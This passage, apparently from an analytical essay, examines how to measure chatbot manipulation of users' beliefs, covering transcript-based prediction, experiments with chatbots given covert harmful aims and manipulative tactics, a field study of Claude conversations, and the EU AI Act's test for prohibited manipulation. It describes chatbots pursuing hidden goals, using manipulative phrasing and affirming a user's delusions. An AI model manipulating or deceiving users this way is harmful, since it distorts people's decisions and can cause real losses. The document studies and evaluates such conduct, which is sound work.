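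A correlation of 0.46 shows that a transcript contains information about belief change, but it is too weak to judge how much a single user's beliefs changed. GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points. Predicting the average change for every user, without using the transcripts, would have given a typical error of about 22.

Even this modest success doesn't show that the chatbot's conduct predicts changes in belief. The models could also use the user's first rating and her messages, which might include statements like "you've convinced me". A user who starts at 95 can fall much further than she can rise, so a simple rule based on the first rating might predict some of the change. Researchers could separate these sources by giving one model only the first rating, another the first rating and the chatbot's messages, and a third the entire conversation. If the second did no better than the first,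 an evaluator could learn little from the chatbot's messages alone about how the user's beliefs changed.

The models also predicted the whole change between two ratings, including any drift that would have happened without the chatbot. To predict a chatbot's influence, researchers would need to train a model on experiments with a control group.

### Telling users about the tactics

Smith and colleagues instead changed what users knew about the chatbot's conduct to see whether their beliefs changed. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half, chosen at random, saw warnings after the chatbot's third reply. The warnings highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactic and described the aim it might serve. People who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than people who didn't.

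The researchers avoided unreliable labels by taking them from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, it generated a plan specifying the tactic and aim, if any, and the warnings displayed that plan. A company could do something similar with its own system, but an outside evaluator would normally have only the conversation.

This is randomised evidence that people respond to information about how a chatbot is trying to influence them. It fits the view of Carroll and colleagues that manipulation depends on covertness. But the warnings may have worked by making people distrust everything the chatbot wrote, including anything true. People who saw the warnings also rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical. Some may have changed their minds but been reluctant to admit it after learning that the chatbot was manipulating them.

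Adding a group that sees equally alarming warnings attached to harmless phrases would help to separate these explanations. If its members resisted the chatbot just as well, general distrust would be enough to explain the result. If they resisted less, identifying the actual tactics would have helped.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

Transcripts from ordinary use show how often risky conversations arise when people choose the subject themselves, instead of discussing what researchers assign them in an experiment. In the largest such study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used automated methods to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a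 thousand, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships.

The study describes a "potential" for distorted beliefs, which is the right word because there was no comparison group. If a user writes that her neighbours are plotting against her and the chatbot agrees, the transcript shows that the chatbot did something wrong, but it doesn't show whether she would have been just as certain a week later without the conversation, or whether a better reply would have changed her mind.

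A developer can still use a count of bad conversations to see which topics cause trouble and whether a new version behaves better than the last. If the old behaviour is mild enough to test ethically, the developer could then run an experiment on those topics, giving some users the old behaviour and others an improved version.

Experiments with a control group have the opposite weakness if they require conversations that would rarely happen otherwise, as with the open persuasion in Kalla's eight-week field experiment. To estimate a chatbot's total influence, a developer therefore also needs to count how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

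### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the relation between conduct and results a legal question. Article 5(1)(a), which has nearly the same wording as the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

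Akbulut and colleagues describe this as a definition based mainly on harmful outcomes, and they argue that evaluators should look for process harms as well. Their description fits the last two conditions, but the Article also requires a certain kind of technique. A chatbot that leads someone into a disastrous investment with honest arguments isn't covered, however large its effect. On a literal reading, a chatbot whose tricks never work isn't covered either. Even if the reference to a technique's aim includes failed attempts, the next condition requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.

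To prove that a system used a manipulative technique, a regulator could rely on transcripts, the company's instructions to the model, and records of its training. The instructions may be the best evidence. In the Google DeepMind experiments, anyone who read the instructions would know that the model had a covert goal, without having to agree on what counts as an appeal to fear. When a model has learned to manipulate people without being instructed to, the regulator would depend more on transcripts, and even careful readers disagree about how to label those.

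A user can receive a manipulative message and still think clearly, so impaired decision-making is a separate question. A regulator could ask users what they understood about their choice, or test whether other people decide differently once they know about the tactic. The warnings that Smith and colleagues displayed are an example of such a test, although it would have to rule out the possibility that people decided differently because the warnings made them more distrustful in general.

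The legal condition about what the person would otherwise have done applies the counterfactual account, and a transcript can't establish whether it is met. An experiment can help, but the answer depends on the comparison group. In the finance experiments, 65% of people who initially preferred the other fund switched after talking with the model told to manipulate, compared with 35% of those who saw cards. If the cards group shows what people would otherwise have done, the model caused at least 30 of every 65 switches. But 62% of people also switched after talking with the model that had only a covert goal. If that group is the baseline instead, the minimum falls to about 3 in 65, and the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

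The Article's wording favours a comparison with the same chatbot without the manipulative technique, because the technique itself must cause the decision. The model with only a covert goal is closer to this than the cards are, but it still hid its purpose, which may itself be deceptive, and it used some of the same cues in the policy conversations. A regulator would need a version that openly recommended the same fund without manipulative techniques.

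A trial also can't show which individuals would have decided differently. The Article refers to groups as well as individuals, which may allow a regulator to rely on averages. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, which is a lower standard than proving what one user would have done. Even so, a company could argue that an advertisement or another chatbot would have led the user to the same decision. On a strict reading, that argument would be a defence even though the company's chatbot manipulated the user.

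Significant harm is the hardest kind to prove by experiment, because researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues used imaginary funds and supplements, and never put more than a small bonus at stake. A regulator handling a serious complaint, by contrast, would know about the harm but have no comparison group. To use the experiments as evidence, she would have to argue that a tactic that changes how people invest imaginary money would also change what they do with their savings.
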